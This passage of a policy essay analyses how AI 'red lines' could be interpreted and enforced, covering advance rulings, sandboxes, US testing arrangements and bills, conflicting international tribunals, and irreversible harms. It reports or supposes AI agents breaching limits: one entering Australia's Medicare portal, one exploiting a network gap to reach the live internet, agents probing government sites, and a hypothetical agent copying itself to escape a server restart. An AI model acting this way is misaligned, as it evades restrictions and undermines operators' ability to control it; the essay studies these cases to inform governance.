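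Because the investigation comes before the act, an advance ruling could prevent some of the harm labelled *H* in the earlier example without lawmakers having to write a rule for everyone.

### A tax letter and a merger

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives advance rulings. A company that wants to split itself in two can describe the transaction, swear to the facts and ask whether its shareholders will owe tax. The IRS replies, usually some months later, with a private letter ruling. The letter generally binds the IRS if the company disclosed every material fact and did what it said it would do. Under the tax code, others may not use or cite the letter as precedent. But the IRS has to publish it with the names and trade secrets removed, and tax lawyers read these letters closely. The Supreme Court said in 1962 that private rulings reveal how the agency interprets the law, even though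 other taxpayers cannot rely on them.

Companies planning a large merger in the European Union need the European Commission's approval before they complete it. Once notified, the Commission has 25 working days for a first review and usually another 90 if it has serious doubts. In 2018 it fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking control of a Portuguese company before getting approval, although the Commission had later approved the purchase (the EU courts subsequently reduced the fine slightly). If the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. An AI red line would need the opposite default, because an overworked authority could otherwise permit a dangerous act by doing nothing.

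### When everybody asked

The EU once ran a much larger notification system, which was nearly overwhelmed by filings. The 1957 Treaty of Rome banned agreements between companies that restrict competition but allowed exemptions for those that did enough good, such as some joint research agreements. From 1962 only the Commission could grant an exemption, and companies generally had to notify it of their agreement first. Notifying cost little and shielded companies from fines while they waited, so many did, and by 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases.

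The Commission reduced the backlog partly by writing rules. From 1967 its "block exemptions" automatically exempted common types of agreement, such as exclusive distribution deals, that met listed conditions. For many of the rest, officials sent "comfort letters" saying that they saw no reason to act and were closing the file. By the late 1990s more than 90% of notifications ended informally, according to the Commission's 1999 White Paper on reforming the system. The EU Court of Justice had held in 1980 that comfort letters did not bind national courts, so a judge could still declare a company's contract void after the company had received one.

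The White Paper also reported that in 35 years the Commission had issued only nine decisions banning a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. Companies that were secretly fixing prices did not notify the Commission, and the officials who might have looked for them were busy reviewing mostly harmless agreements.

Regulation 1/2003 abolished the system from 1 May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements, and national authorities and courts can also apply the exemption. The Commission kept a procedure for informal guidance on novel questions but apparently issued no letters under it before relaxing the conditions in 2022. It did revive the comfort letter in April 2020, when makers of generic drugs wanted to coordinate supplies for COVID-19 patients.

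A red line on frontier training would produce far fewer requests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. As an invented example, if each lab asked about six planned runs or releases a year, and each request took four specialists 30 working days, the authority would need 3,600 days of specialist work a year, or about 16 full-time staff. The difficulty would be finding people with the right skills and giving them enough computing power. The Institute warns that a federal testing requirement would have force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could keep pace with every frontier release.

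With a red line on use, such as a ban on mass surveillance, the authority could easily repeat the EU's experience and soon need its own block exemptions.

### Sandboxes

The closest thing to an advance ruling in the EU's AI Act is the regulatory sandbox. A company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan it has agreed with the authority. The authority explains what the law requires and writes an exit report, which the company can later use as evidence that it complied. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the Act for what it did in the sandbox, but it must still pay for any damage it causes to others. The Act gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, and the 2026 Regulation that added the two new prohibitions extended the deadline to 2 August 2027.

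A sandbox could help a company that wanted to sell the welfare agency a fraud detector based on late rent. It is much less suited to a frontier training run, because small companies get priority and the Act mostly does not regulate research until a product reaches the market. Other companies may not learn much either, since the authority can publish an exit report only if the applicant agrees.

### Tests that nobody has to take

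CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The tests can show a developer what its model is able to do, but they do not settle whether releasing it is legal, and a reassuring result does not give the developer immunity.

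In June 2026 President Trump extended this approach with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to "covered frontier models" before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days and that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models are covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it.

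In practice the government has gone further than the order suggests. Later that June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later a White House official said the government did not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). By October, Conner was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A developer therefore cannot tell from any public text whether its model is covered, whether it needs permission or what assurance that permission gives. The arrangement can delay a release as pre-clearance does, but it gives the developer even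 less certainty than a comfort letter.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the government a clear legal power to block dangerous models, though none had become law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | What happens before a model goes into use | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval to release it | Independent verification organisations |
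| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | It must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full system of pre-clearance, but its approval requirement applies at release. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model, so such a requirement would not have stopped it. The SAFE AI Act would have models tested before companies use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency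 orders almost immediately.

Two of the bills rely on independent testers, but that profession barely exists. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are so few labs.

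None of the three proposals appears to let a developer ask whether a planned act would be prohibited. Approval instead concerns whether a finished model is safe enough.

### A training run that improves itself

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Under such a ban, a developer could be unsure whether its next training run was legal.

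A ban worded like the first Beijing red line would forbid systems that improve themselves without a person's explicit approval and help. A developer might plan a ten-week run in which its current model proposes changes to the training code, tries them on small models and keeps the ones that work. Every Friday afternoon, an engineer reviews the week's changes and signs them off. If there are 400 changes and she has four hours, she can spend 36 seconds on each. The developer asks for a ruling on whether her signature counts as explicit approval or is only a formality.

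To answer, the authority would need to know at least:

- which decisions the model makes alone and which wait for a person
- what the engineer sees, and how often she has rejected a change
- whether the model can alter the code that monitors or stops the run
- how much computing power the run will use, and how capable the developer expects the result to be
- what happened in earlier runs, including any that went wrong
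- what would make the developer stop.

The record of earlier runs is particularly important because a developer could describe its plan accurately but leave out why it was worried. Any material omission should cancel the ruling's protection, as it does with tax rulings.

The authority might answer that the run is legal if the engineer approves each change before the model adopts it and the model cannot access the monitoring code. The developer would probably complain that this limits the run to the pace at which one engineer can review changes, but a ban that requires a person's approval is meant to do that.

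Deciding how long the ruling stays valid is harder. A tax ruling can last because the transaction is over once the company carries it out, but this run is meant to change the model that the ruling describes. If the model had already begun adopting changes every week, a ruling issued after a 30-day review would describe a model four rounds out of date. The ruling should therefore come before the run starts and expire after ten weeks. It should expire sooner if the run exceeds its computing budget, the model passes an agreed score on tests of research ability, or the developer changes how the engineer approves the model's work.

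Developers might also split one forbidden run into five smaller ones and get a ruling on each. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the total computing power used in the original training run and any later substantial modification, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would cross that threshold if the developer later added 3 × 10²⁵. Whoever issues a ruling could add up computing power in the same way, but they would also need the capability test, because a model that is good at research may find a way to improve with very little extra computing.

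When the ruling expires, the developer should have to pause until it gets a new one. This would turn the advance ruling into pre-clearance for the rest of the run, which seems unavoidable when the activity itself changes the facts.

### What other developers may read

The applicant will want the ruling kept secret, but its competitors face the same question. A published version could state that approving each change beforehand counts as explicit approval and that signing off a week's changes afterwards does not. It could omit the developer's name, computing budget and training method. With only about five frontier labs, rivals might still guess who had asked, so the authority could delay publication until the training run was over. The training method may have to stay secret for longer, since it could show others how to build a self-improving system, but competitors can understand the ruling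 without it.

The authority should also publish refusals. An applicant for a tax ruling can withdraw its request when it learns the answer will be unfavourable, so favourable rulings are overrepresented among those published. If AI developers could do the same, outsiders would see a growing list of what the red line allows but very little of what it forbids.

A developer that relied in good faith on a ruling published for another developer should be able to ask for a lower fine, but it should not be able to claim that its own run was legal, because the authority never examined that run.

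### Honest doubts and clever questions

For an honest applicant, an advance ruling largely removes the problem of fair notice, since a developer whose plan the authority has rejected cannot claim it didn't know the plan was prohibited. The ruling can also prevent harm that a court could only punish later. But the authority hears only from the developer, whereas in court an opposing party would attack a weak argument. Nobody in a confidential ruling procedure represents the people the training run might endanger. The authority could assign a second team to argue against each request, though this would require more staff and delay the answer.

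Capture is a serious risk with so few applicants. The same officials would deal with the same five companies, depend on them for technical explanations and perhaps hope to work for them. The companies also try to shape the authority's powers. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition had asked for the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards. Another reason to publish rulings is that private ones could undo such standards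 one plan at a time.

Developers can also ask strategically. One might ask only whether its approval process is adequate, then present a favourable answer as official approval of the whole run. Another might file a request to gain immunity while it continues its work, as companies could under the EU's old system. The authority can deal with both by stating exactly which facts it considered and giving no immunity before it answers.

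It has no such remedy against a developer that never asks. The nine prohibitions in 35 years suggest that a voluntary procedure mostly attracts applicants who expect approval. Rulings on request would therefore work best for borderline cases. The most dangerous acts, such as starting a large self-improving run, would need compulsory pre-clearance. Lawmakers would have to define "large" in advance so that developers knew when they had to apply.

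## Several bodies interpreting the same red line

A developer with a favourable ruling from one authority may still face another that reads the same red line differently. Within one country, a higher court would eventually choose between the two readings, but most international bodies have no court above them. Each body's treaty or statute limits the questions it can answer and the states or companies it can bind, and its procedure limits the evidence it sees. Two bodies can therefore reach opposite results even when both do their work properly.

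### Two tests for control

The clearest precedent is a disagreement about the word "control". In 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for arming, training and financing Nicaragua's contra rebels, but not for the rebels' killings and kidnappings. It ruled that those would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

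In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only in an international war, so the judges had to decide whether Yugoslavia was fighting in Bosnia through the Bosnian Serb forces. Because the law of war had no test for this, they turned to the rules on state responsibility, but found the International Court of Justice's test too strict for organised armed groups. They required only "overall control", meaning that a state supports a group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state need not have directed any particular crime.

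The Court replied in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), a case about the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. Serbia had given those forces substantial money and military help, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the massacre. The Court kept its own test and said that overall control stretched the link between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It added that the tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, but by twelve to three that it had failed to prevent it. In his dissent, the Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, preferred overall control where a state and an armed group share a criminal aim (International Court of Justice, 2007).

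Antonio Cassese, a judge in the Tadić appeal, thought the Court's reasoning circular. The Court relied partly on articles by the International Law Commission, but Cassese (2007) argued in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* that the Commission had taken the test from the Court's own 1986 judgment, and that neither had shown that states accepted it. He also warned that a state could escape responsibility by acting through an armed group, since an outsider can rarely prove what orders the state gave. Cassese was defending his own decision, but the Court did leave the circularity objection unanswered.

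The choice between the overall control and effective control tests could decide an AI case. Suppose a government pays a militia, gives it AI agents for cyberattacks and helps plan its campaigns. One agent then copies itself into a foreign hospital's network without anyone ordering it to. The government might be responsible under overall control but probably not under effective control.

The two tests now coexist because courts apply them to different questions. The Court accepted in 2007 that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, and the International Criminal Court has since used it for that purpose.

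### One nuclear plant, three forums

Different bodies can also take up the same facts at the same time. Ireland objected to the MOX Plant, a nuclear fuel factory at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. It started one case against Britain under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and another under OSPAR, a treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic. European Community law also covered the plant, and the European Commission took Ireland to the European Court of Justice for taking the dispute outside the Community's courts.

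Britain argued in 2001 that the dispute belonged under the other treaties. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which was considering emergency measures, disagreed. Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, quotes the tribunal's view that rights and obligations in separate treaties "have a separate existence" even when they are identical. Judges might apply the same words differently because each treaty has its own purpose, drafting history and later practice. Governments could therefore copy one definition of "self-replication" into three AI treaties and have it interpreted differently under each.

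The OSPAR tribunal rejected Ireland's request for information about the plant in 2003. In May 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken European law by taking the dispute to another tribunal, and Ireland dropped its law of the sea case the following year. None of the three forums decided whether the plant's discharges were lawful. The overlap ended because both governments had accepted one court's exclusive authority over disputes of this kind, whereas the United States and China have no such court in common.

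### A toolbox for rules

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish lawyer, wrote his study as chairman of an International Law Commission group on fragmentation, the growth of conflicting readings of the same or overlapping law. In his view, this happens because the world has no general legislature, so governments write trade, environmental and human rights law separately, and each field develops its own experts and priorities. He thinks the resulting differences reflect aims that people really hold and so aren't mere mistakes. But because of these differences, people can't predict how officials will respond to what they do, and their rights depend on which body hears the case.

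The study offers lawyers several tools:

- Read two rules as compatible where the words allow it.
- Prefer a specific rule to a general one.
- Prefer a later treaty to an earlier one between the same parties.
- Give priority to a few higher rules, such as obligations under the UN Charter.
- Interpret a treaty in the light of other international law that binds its parties.

These tools help much less when two interpreters disagree about one rule than when one interpreter has two rules. Koskenniemi says that the conflict between the Nicaragua and Tadić tests falls, strictly speaking, outside the study, and the Commission left questions about each institution's powers to the institutions themselves. For such conflicts, he suggests only that states adopt new law or that the institutions coordinate in future. The Commission "took note" of 42 conclusions, according to the United Nations, and did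 not turn the study into a treaty.

Other lawyers think the danger is exaggerated because tribunals read and cite one another. Jonathan Charney's *Is International Law Threatened by Multiple International Tribunals?* (1998) compared decisions on core subjects, including treaty interpretation and state responsibility, and found broad agreement. Even the 2007 genocide judgment partly supports this view. The International Court of Justice disagreed with the Yugoslavia tribunal about one legal test but agreed with it on most of what had happened. The court treated the tribunal's factual findings at trial as "highly persuasive" and accepted its conclusion that the killers at Srebrenica had intended genocide.

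Charney's view is probably right about courts, despite exceptions such as Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates, in which the Court rejected an expert committee's reading. Courts converge because they publish their reasons and their judges have similar training, but many of the bodies that might interpret an AI red line are not courts, and some would work in secret.

### Who could interpret an AI red line

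| Body | Legal authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice, AI Office and national authorities | Binding decisions | Only EU law |
| Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention | Can recommend interpretations | The treaty lists no forbidden systems |
| UN Security Council | Can bind every UN member | Five states have a veto |
| UN General Assembly and Global Dialogue | Influence only | No power to enforce |
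| International Court of Justice | Binding in disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction | Advisory opinions do not bind |
| National AI safety institutes | Usually influence only | Depend on developers for access |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No public mandate to settle definitions | Two members, so either can block |
| China's proposed world AI organisation | Depends on its charter | Leading AI states may stay out |

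Only the EU bodies combine a detailed prohibition with the power to collect evidence and punish violations. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, but it leaves each party to consider whether to ban particular uses. Schwab and colleagues point out that its text mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction.

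Safety institutes, by contrast, have technical knowledge but no power. They could still have a lot of influence, since a regulator without its own laboratory may adopt an institute's view of what a model did.

China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) suggests that it should set binding standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance and resolve disputes, starting with a general treaty and adding detail through protocols. These are the blog's ideas, not an adopted charter. An organisation with those powers could reduce fragmentation if nearly every country joined, but if the United States stayed out, the organisation would be one more body interpreting the same red lines.

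### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

National governments are already writing their own versions of the red lines. Schwab and colleagues looked for them in twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts, sorted each relevant provision by what it required and of whom, and asked outside experts to check the results. They also recorded where a completed search had found nothing. They left out court rulings and military and national security law, and chose the jurisdictions for variety, so their percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

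They found 127 prohibitions concerning general-purpose AI, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

Only 43% of the prohibitions fall within the six risk areas from the Global Call's workshops. A longer list from a 2025 expert meeting raises the share to 54%, mainly because it includes human rights and justice. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Across all twenty jurisdictions, the researchers found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates.

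Several governments address loss of control, but they describe it differently. Emirati ethics documents say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out when developers should not proceed. No two of these share a threshold. None of the 127 prohibitions states a level of capability at which it begins to apply, and 56% do not mention how to detect a breach.

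Numerical thresholds can also differ between jurisdictions. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore faces the EU's stricter duties but is outside Korea's category. Its developer can satisfy both governments by following the EU's rules, but could not if one government required what the other prohibited.

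### An agent copies itself

Suppose two treaties both forbid AI systems to "self-replicate without authorisation". A shipping company whose home state belongs to both treaties runs an agent on its own server. The agent reads a notice that the server will restart at midnight, which would interrupt its work. It copies its model, instructions and memory to another of the company's servers and starts the copy. The company had allowed the agent to start programs on both machines, but nobody had approved a second agent. Both agents run for forty minutes before an engineer stops them.

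A regional regulator enforces the first treaty, which aims to keep people in charge of AI. It can demand the logs, which show that the agent made the copy seconds after reading the notice. The regulator decides that permission to start programs did not include permission to start another agent. It finds that the agent self-replicated and orders the company to disable the feature.

A commission of states interprets the second treaty, which is meant to stop AI from spreading beyond its operators' reach. The commission has only a short report, passed on by the government, in which the company calls the copy a backup. It notes that the company owned both servers and easily stopped both agents, and finds no self-replication.

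Koskenniemi's tools do not settle this. The sentences are identical, so neither treaty is more specific, and preferring the later treaty would not help states that had joined only one. The bodies could try to agree on what "authorisation" means, but their treaties' different purposes would still lead them to different interpretations. They also have different evidence. If the commission had seen the logs, it might have doubted that the copy was a backup.

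Both readings may be usable if they have different consequences. The wide reading would suit a duty to report incidents, because an unnecessary report does little harm, while the narrower reading would suit punishment. Drafters could use two terms, so that any unapproved "self-copying" triggers a report and only "self-replication" beyond the operator's control breaches the red line.

### Choosing between two readings

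A single referral court would be the most complete remedy. Either body could pause its case and ask the court what "self-replicate" means, as national judges in the EU refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Around 2000, two presidents of the International Court of Justice suggested that other tribunals refer doubtful points of international law to it, but governments never created such a system. A referral can easily take more than a year. The United States' objections to the WTO's Appellate Body and to global AI governance also suggest that it would refuse to join.

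A shared technical panel should be easier to accept because it would decide only facts. In the shipping case, the panel could establish when the agent read the notice, what it copied and whether the copy could run alone, but not whether general permission to start programs counts as authorisation. Both bodies would have to accept the panel's findings, much as the International Court of Justice largely accepted the Yugoslavia tribunal's. The safety institutes could supply the experts, but the panel would also need a legal right to see the logs.

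Deferring to the first ruling would take little work and give developers an early answer, but it would also encourage them to take their case to the more lenient body first. Under that rule, the commission's reading would have prevailed if it had ruled a week earlier, even though it had worse evidence than the regulator. A second body should therefore defer only if the first had access to the logs and heard someone argue against the company. It should also explain any departure publicly. Similarly, states that depart from international civil aviation standards must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization.

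Defaulting to the stricter reading suits a prohibition meant to have no exceptions, and a company operating in both treaty areas might follow that reading anyway. But the default would let the most cautious body set the rule for states that never gave it that power. Sometimes there is no stricter reading to choose. If a law on essential services required the shipping company's agent to keep a running copy in case a server failed, the company would break that law by obeying the regulator.

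It is also hard to justify punishing a company under the stricter reading, because a company facing conflicting rulings might not have had fair notice. The stricter reading would work better as the basis for a temporary order. The company would disable self-copying while the technical panel established the facts, and the treaties' parties would then have, say, ninety days to settle the red line's meaning by vote. If they failed to agree, the order should continue only if the panel had found that the agent could make copies its operator might be unable to stop.

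## When the first breach cannot be undone

Developing a red line through precedent requires someone to notice a breach and bring it before a court or other body. That body must survive with its authority intact and be able to order something that still makes a difference. An irreversible breach could remove any of these conditions. If an AI system secretly helps someone make a pathogen, there may be no case until the outbreak. If an agent has spread copies of itself across thousands of computers that nobody can find, judges could declare a breach, but nobody could carry out an order to shut the copies down, or even a temporary order to disable self-copying.

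Harm that is irreversible for its victim does not always prevent a precedent. On 3 March 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do all it could to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the Court considered Germany's complaint about his case. Arizona executed him that day. Germany continued the case, and in 2001 the Court held that its interim orders are legally binding. The ruling came too late for LaGrand, but lawyers could cite it for other prisoners. (Texas still executed one of them, José Medellín, in 2008 despite a similar order.)

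Two arguments support writing a definition before the first case. The first is that the first victims should not have to suffer so that everyone else can have legal certainty, which applies to any serious harm. The second is that after some breaches nobody could use the lesson. This applies to far fewer red lines, but for those, precedent cannot work at all.

### Trial and error

The second argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguished disasters that people can endure from those that are "terminal". People learned to manage fires, car accidents and epidemics because these happened many times and the survivors adjusted. An existential disaster would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its future, so Bostrom concluded that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error. The historian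 Yuval Noah Harari applies the same reasoning to AI in his statement supporting the Global Call for AI Red Lines, warning that "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

Bostrom's category is narrow enough to exclude even a conventional world war, which he counts as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He also warns that it would be foolish to be confident that people have already imagined every significant risk, which is a problem for anyone drafting a complete list of prohibitions.

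His first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No court could have waited for that to happen before ruling on whether the risk was acceptable. But igniting the atmosphere this way turned out to be physically impossible, so a ban based on that fear would have been a mistake.

### How many warnings to expect

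A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many cases a court might learn from before an irreversible breach. Suppose each breach is irreversible with probability *q*, independently of the others, and let *E* be the expected number of reversible breaches before the first irreversible one. The first breach is reversible with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the court gains one case and can expect *E* more. So *E* = (1 − *q*)(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = (1 − *q*)/*q*.

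| *q* | Expected reversible breaches first | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13% |

When *q* is 0.2, the first breach has a one-in-five chance of being irreversible, even though an average of four reversible breaches come before the first irreversible one. Three cases may also be too few to settle a rule. The WTO's Appellate Body had ruled against zeroing several times before 2008, but panels were still disagreeing with it.

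The assumption of independence is doubtful because AI systems are becoming more capable. An engineer can end a weak agent's escape by unplugging a server, but a stronger agent might already have moved to another one. Suppose *q* is 0.05 for the first breach, then rises to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1. The expected number of reversible breaches before the first irreversible one is about three. A government that assumed *q* would stay at 0.05 would expect 19, so mild early incidents could make it far too relaxed. Breaches may also happen at the same time. If thousands of copies of one model share a flaw, they could all fail in the same afternoon, long before a court rules on the first breach.

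Supporters of precedent can reply that people learn from each case. If *q*, the chance that a breach is irreversible, starts at 0.2 and better safeguards halve it after every reversible breach, there is about a 65% chance that an irreversible breach never happens. If *q* stays constant and breaches continue, one eventually will. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they are meant to contain. All these values of *q* are invented, and nobody has enough data to estimate the real one for loss of control over AI.

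### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a related argument that does not depend on extinction. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can justify restricting it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest, which people can still clear after they learn more about its value, but cannot preserve once they have cleared it. The "quasi-option value" is what they gain by waiting for that information. Even a decision-maker who is not risk-averse should count it.

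In an invented example, a developer can publish a model's weights now or wait a year. Publishing now brings a benefit of 60 in the first year and 100 afterwards. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes harm of 500 and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing now is therefore worth 60 + 100 − 0.2 × 500, or 60 on average, while never publishing is worth zero. If those are the only options, the developer should publish. But if a year of tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100, or 80 on average, and the quasi-option value is the 20 it gains over publishing now.

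If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting is worth zero and the developer would do better to publish at once. The argument therefore supports a delay only if people can use it to learn. It also doesn't support a permanent ban, because never publishing is worth less here than either publishing at once or waiting for the tests.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For AI, the basic estimate of the danger may likewise matter more than quasi-option value.

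Irreversible losses can also occur on both sides. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time passes. A patient who dies while regulators hold back a useful medical model has suffered an irreversible loss. Sunstein's more useful sense of irreversibility is a loss of flexibility, so precautions can be worth taking now to keep choices open later. A ban on publishing a model's weights preserves the choice to publish them next year, but it doesn't help a patient who dies in the meantime.

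### Learning from smaller failures

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the demand for "trial without error" in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that new technologies often make people safer, and that a society that forbids every trial until someone proves it harmless never learns what would have protected it. He generally preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, to predicting and preventing dangers, but he made an exception for dangers that people can predict well and know how to counter.

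Resilience does not help when nobody can recover from the loss, so Wildavsky does not refute Bostrom. But he gives drafters a good reason to protect experiments. The Global Call's wording on self-replication covers development, so a laboratory could not build a self-copying system in a sealed network to learn how to stop it. A ban on self-replication itself, with an exception for authorised tests, would allow that research.

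A recent failure at OpenAI is some evidence that people can learn from small breaches. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the company's restrictions and used a chatbot service on the public internet. It should have seen only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for other weaknesses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

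On 18 November, OpenAI published its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) gives the main rules. Training takes place offline, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Within two months of a fairly minor failure, OpenAI had published a time limit close to the thirty seconds in the earlier invented example. The limit applies to the company's own research, though, not to an agent moving a customer's records.

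It was also OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after the August pause, staff had to halt a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. That rule could speed up the response to an alert but did not close the gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI seems to have learned from each incident mostly about the weakness it exposed.

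OpenAI could learn from the September incident because it noticed the agent's access and could still stop the run. If the agent had hidden its access or kept running elsewhere, OpenAI would have had much less chance to learn from it. The new rules are also only one company's, and no public body has decided whether such an escape crosses a red line.

### Acting before the final judgment

Courts can sometimes act before the harm is complete by ordering provisional measures, which are temporary instructions that protect the parties' rights while a case continues. In 1999, Japan was catching southern bluefin tuna under an "experimental" programme on top of its normal quota. Australia and New Zealand said this endangered a stock that was already at its lowest recorded level. On 30 July they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for provisional measures.

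On 27 August, the tribunal ordered all three countries to keep to the quotas they had last agreed and to count any experimental catch against those quotas. The judges said they could not settle the scientific dispute, but they thought the countries should act with "prudence and caution". They could issue the order without finding that Japan had broken the law. The following August, the arbitrators who took over the main case decided they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

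Waiting four weeks for a court order was quick enough in the fishing case, and it might be quick enough for a ten-week training run if another government knew about the run in time. It would be far too slow to stop an agent that copies itself within seconds. News of even the small Medicare breach took almost three months to reach the Australian government. A government can also ignore a court order that arrives in time, as LaGrand's execution showed. For the fastest harms, someone close to the system must have the authority to stop it before the legal questions are settled.

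Advisory opinions, general comments and advance rulings avoid the delay, but a committee that decides many hypothetical cases in detail is effectively writing a definition in advance. Relying on these instruments therefore means accepting the irreversibility argument.

### Which red lines cannot wait

The irreversibility argument applies much more to some of the red lines that campaigners propose than to others. Most of the prohibitions in the table are examples from the Global Call, and the ratings are rough judgments about a serious first breach.

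| Proposed red line | Can people undo the harm? | Would they notice the breach? | How quickly does harm follow? | Case for defining it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority over nuclear launches | No, after a launch | Delegation may be secret | Minutes | Strong |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No, after an attack | Often only after an attack | Weeks or months | Strong |
| Unauthorised self-replication | Only while operators can reach every copy | Not if the system hides its copies | Seconds or minutes | Strong |
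| Systems that nobody can shut down | Perhaps not | Perhaps only when someone tries | Varies | Strong |
| Cyberattacks on essential services | Mostly, but not deaths | Damage yes, culprit perhaps not | Hours | Moderate |
| Autonomous weapons that kill | No, for the victims | Often disputed | Seconds | Moderate |
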